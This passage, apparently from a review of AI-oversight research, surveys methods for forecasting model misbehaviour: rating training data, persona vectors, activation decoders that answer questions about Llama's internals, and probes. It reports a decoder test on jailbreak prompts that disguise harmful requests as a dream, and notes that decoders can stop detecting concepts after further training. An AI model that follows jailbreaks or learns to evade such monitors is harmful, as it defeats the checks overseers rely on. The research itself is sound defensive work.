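Forecasters can also have a language model read the training data instead of using activations. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested this on 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. When they asked leading models whether the training would make a particular misbehaviour more common, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.65. It rose to 0.80 when they had a model rate how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour, and combined those ratings with how often that misbehaviour had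 emerged in other training runs and how prone the model already was to it.

That method's Brier score was 0.134. About 22% of the cases were positive, so always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.17, and the method's skill was therefore only about 0.2. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and it was unclear whether removing the data they flagged improved open-ended conversations. Still, forecasts of misbehaviour from activations should have to beat this method, which needs no access to the model's internals.

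Another weakness of persona vectors is that someone has to choose the traits beforehand. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight of these vectors to compare two datasets that taught a model the same false facts in different ways. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the datasets on every fact. The paper warns that such a check can't flag a kind of failure nobody anticipated.

### Decoders that answer questions about activations

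Researchers have therefore started to train decoders, which are language models that read another model's activations and answer any question about them. Behavior Forecasters are related, but they read the transcript of a run instead. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), Huang, Choi and colleagues train a decoder for Llama 3.1 8B in three steps:

1. Llama reads the first 32 tokens of a passage from the web. An encoder reduces its activations for each of the last 16 tokens to the 16 most active concepts from a list of 32,768.
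2. The decoder receives these concepts and learns to predict the next 16 tokens of the passage. The encoder learns at the same time which concepts are useful for this.
3. The decoder then practises answering questions about what Llama assumes about its users, such as whether they are married.

One test of the decoder used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. The decoder received Llama's activations for the prompt but not the reply. When the prompts disguised the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, scored below 30%.

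This is promising, because nobody had trained the decoder to recognise jailbreaks. But every prompt in the test had already led Llama to give a harmful reply, so the result doesn't show how often the decoder would raise a false alarm. The researchers also tried three wordings of their question and reported the best result for each method and type of jailbreak.

A decoder's answer can also be wrong or made up, so Huang and colleagues check it against the concepts the decoder received. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, while the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, a concept related to legal matters and responsibility was among the most active. This supports the decoder's answer but doesn't prove that concern about liability caused the refusals. A decoder's failure to mention a concept is even weaker evidence, since *When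 Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that similar decoders can fail to detect particular concepts after further training.

### Who can make these forecasts?

Anyone can probe an open model, but normally only the developer can read the activations of a closed one. An airline that uses Claude or ChatGPT through an API can train an assessor or rerun a request, but it can't train a probe. The published tests described here used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how well probes would work on the leading closed models.

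Developers who do have access must also check that a probe still works after they update the model. Some evidence on this is encouraging. Kirin trained probes to rank finished answers from one version of Ouro, and they worked almost as well on two sibling versions without retraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors remained informative across stages of training, though it describes them as a summary of what a model represents, not a full account of how it works. A developer could give customers a probe's forecast with each answer, but customers would need to see how often the probe's past forecasts had been right before relying on it.
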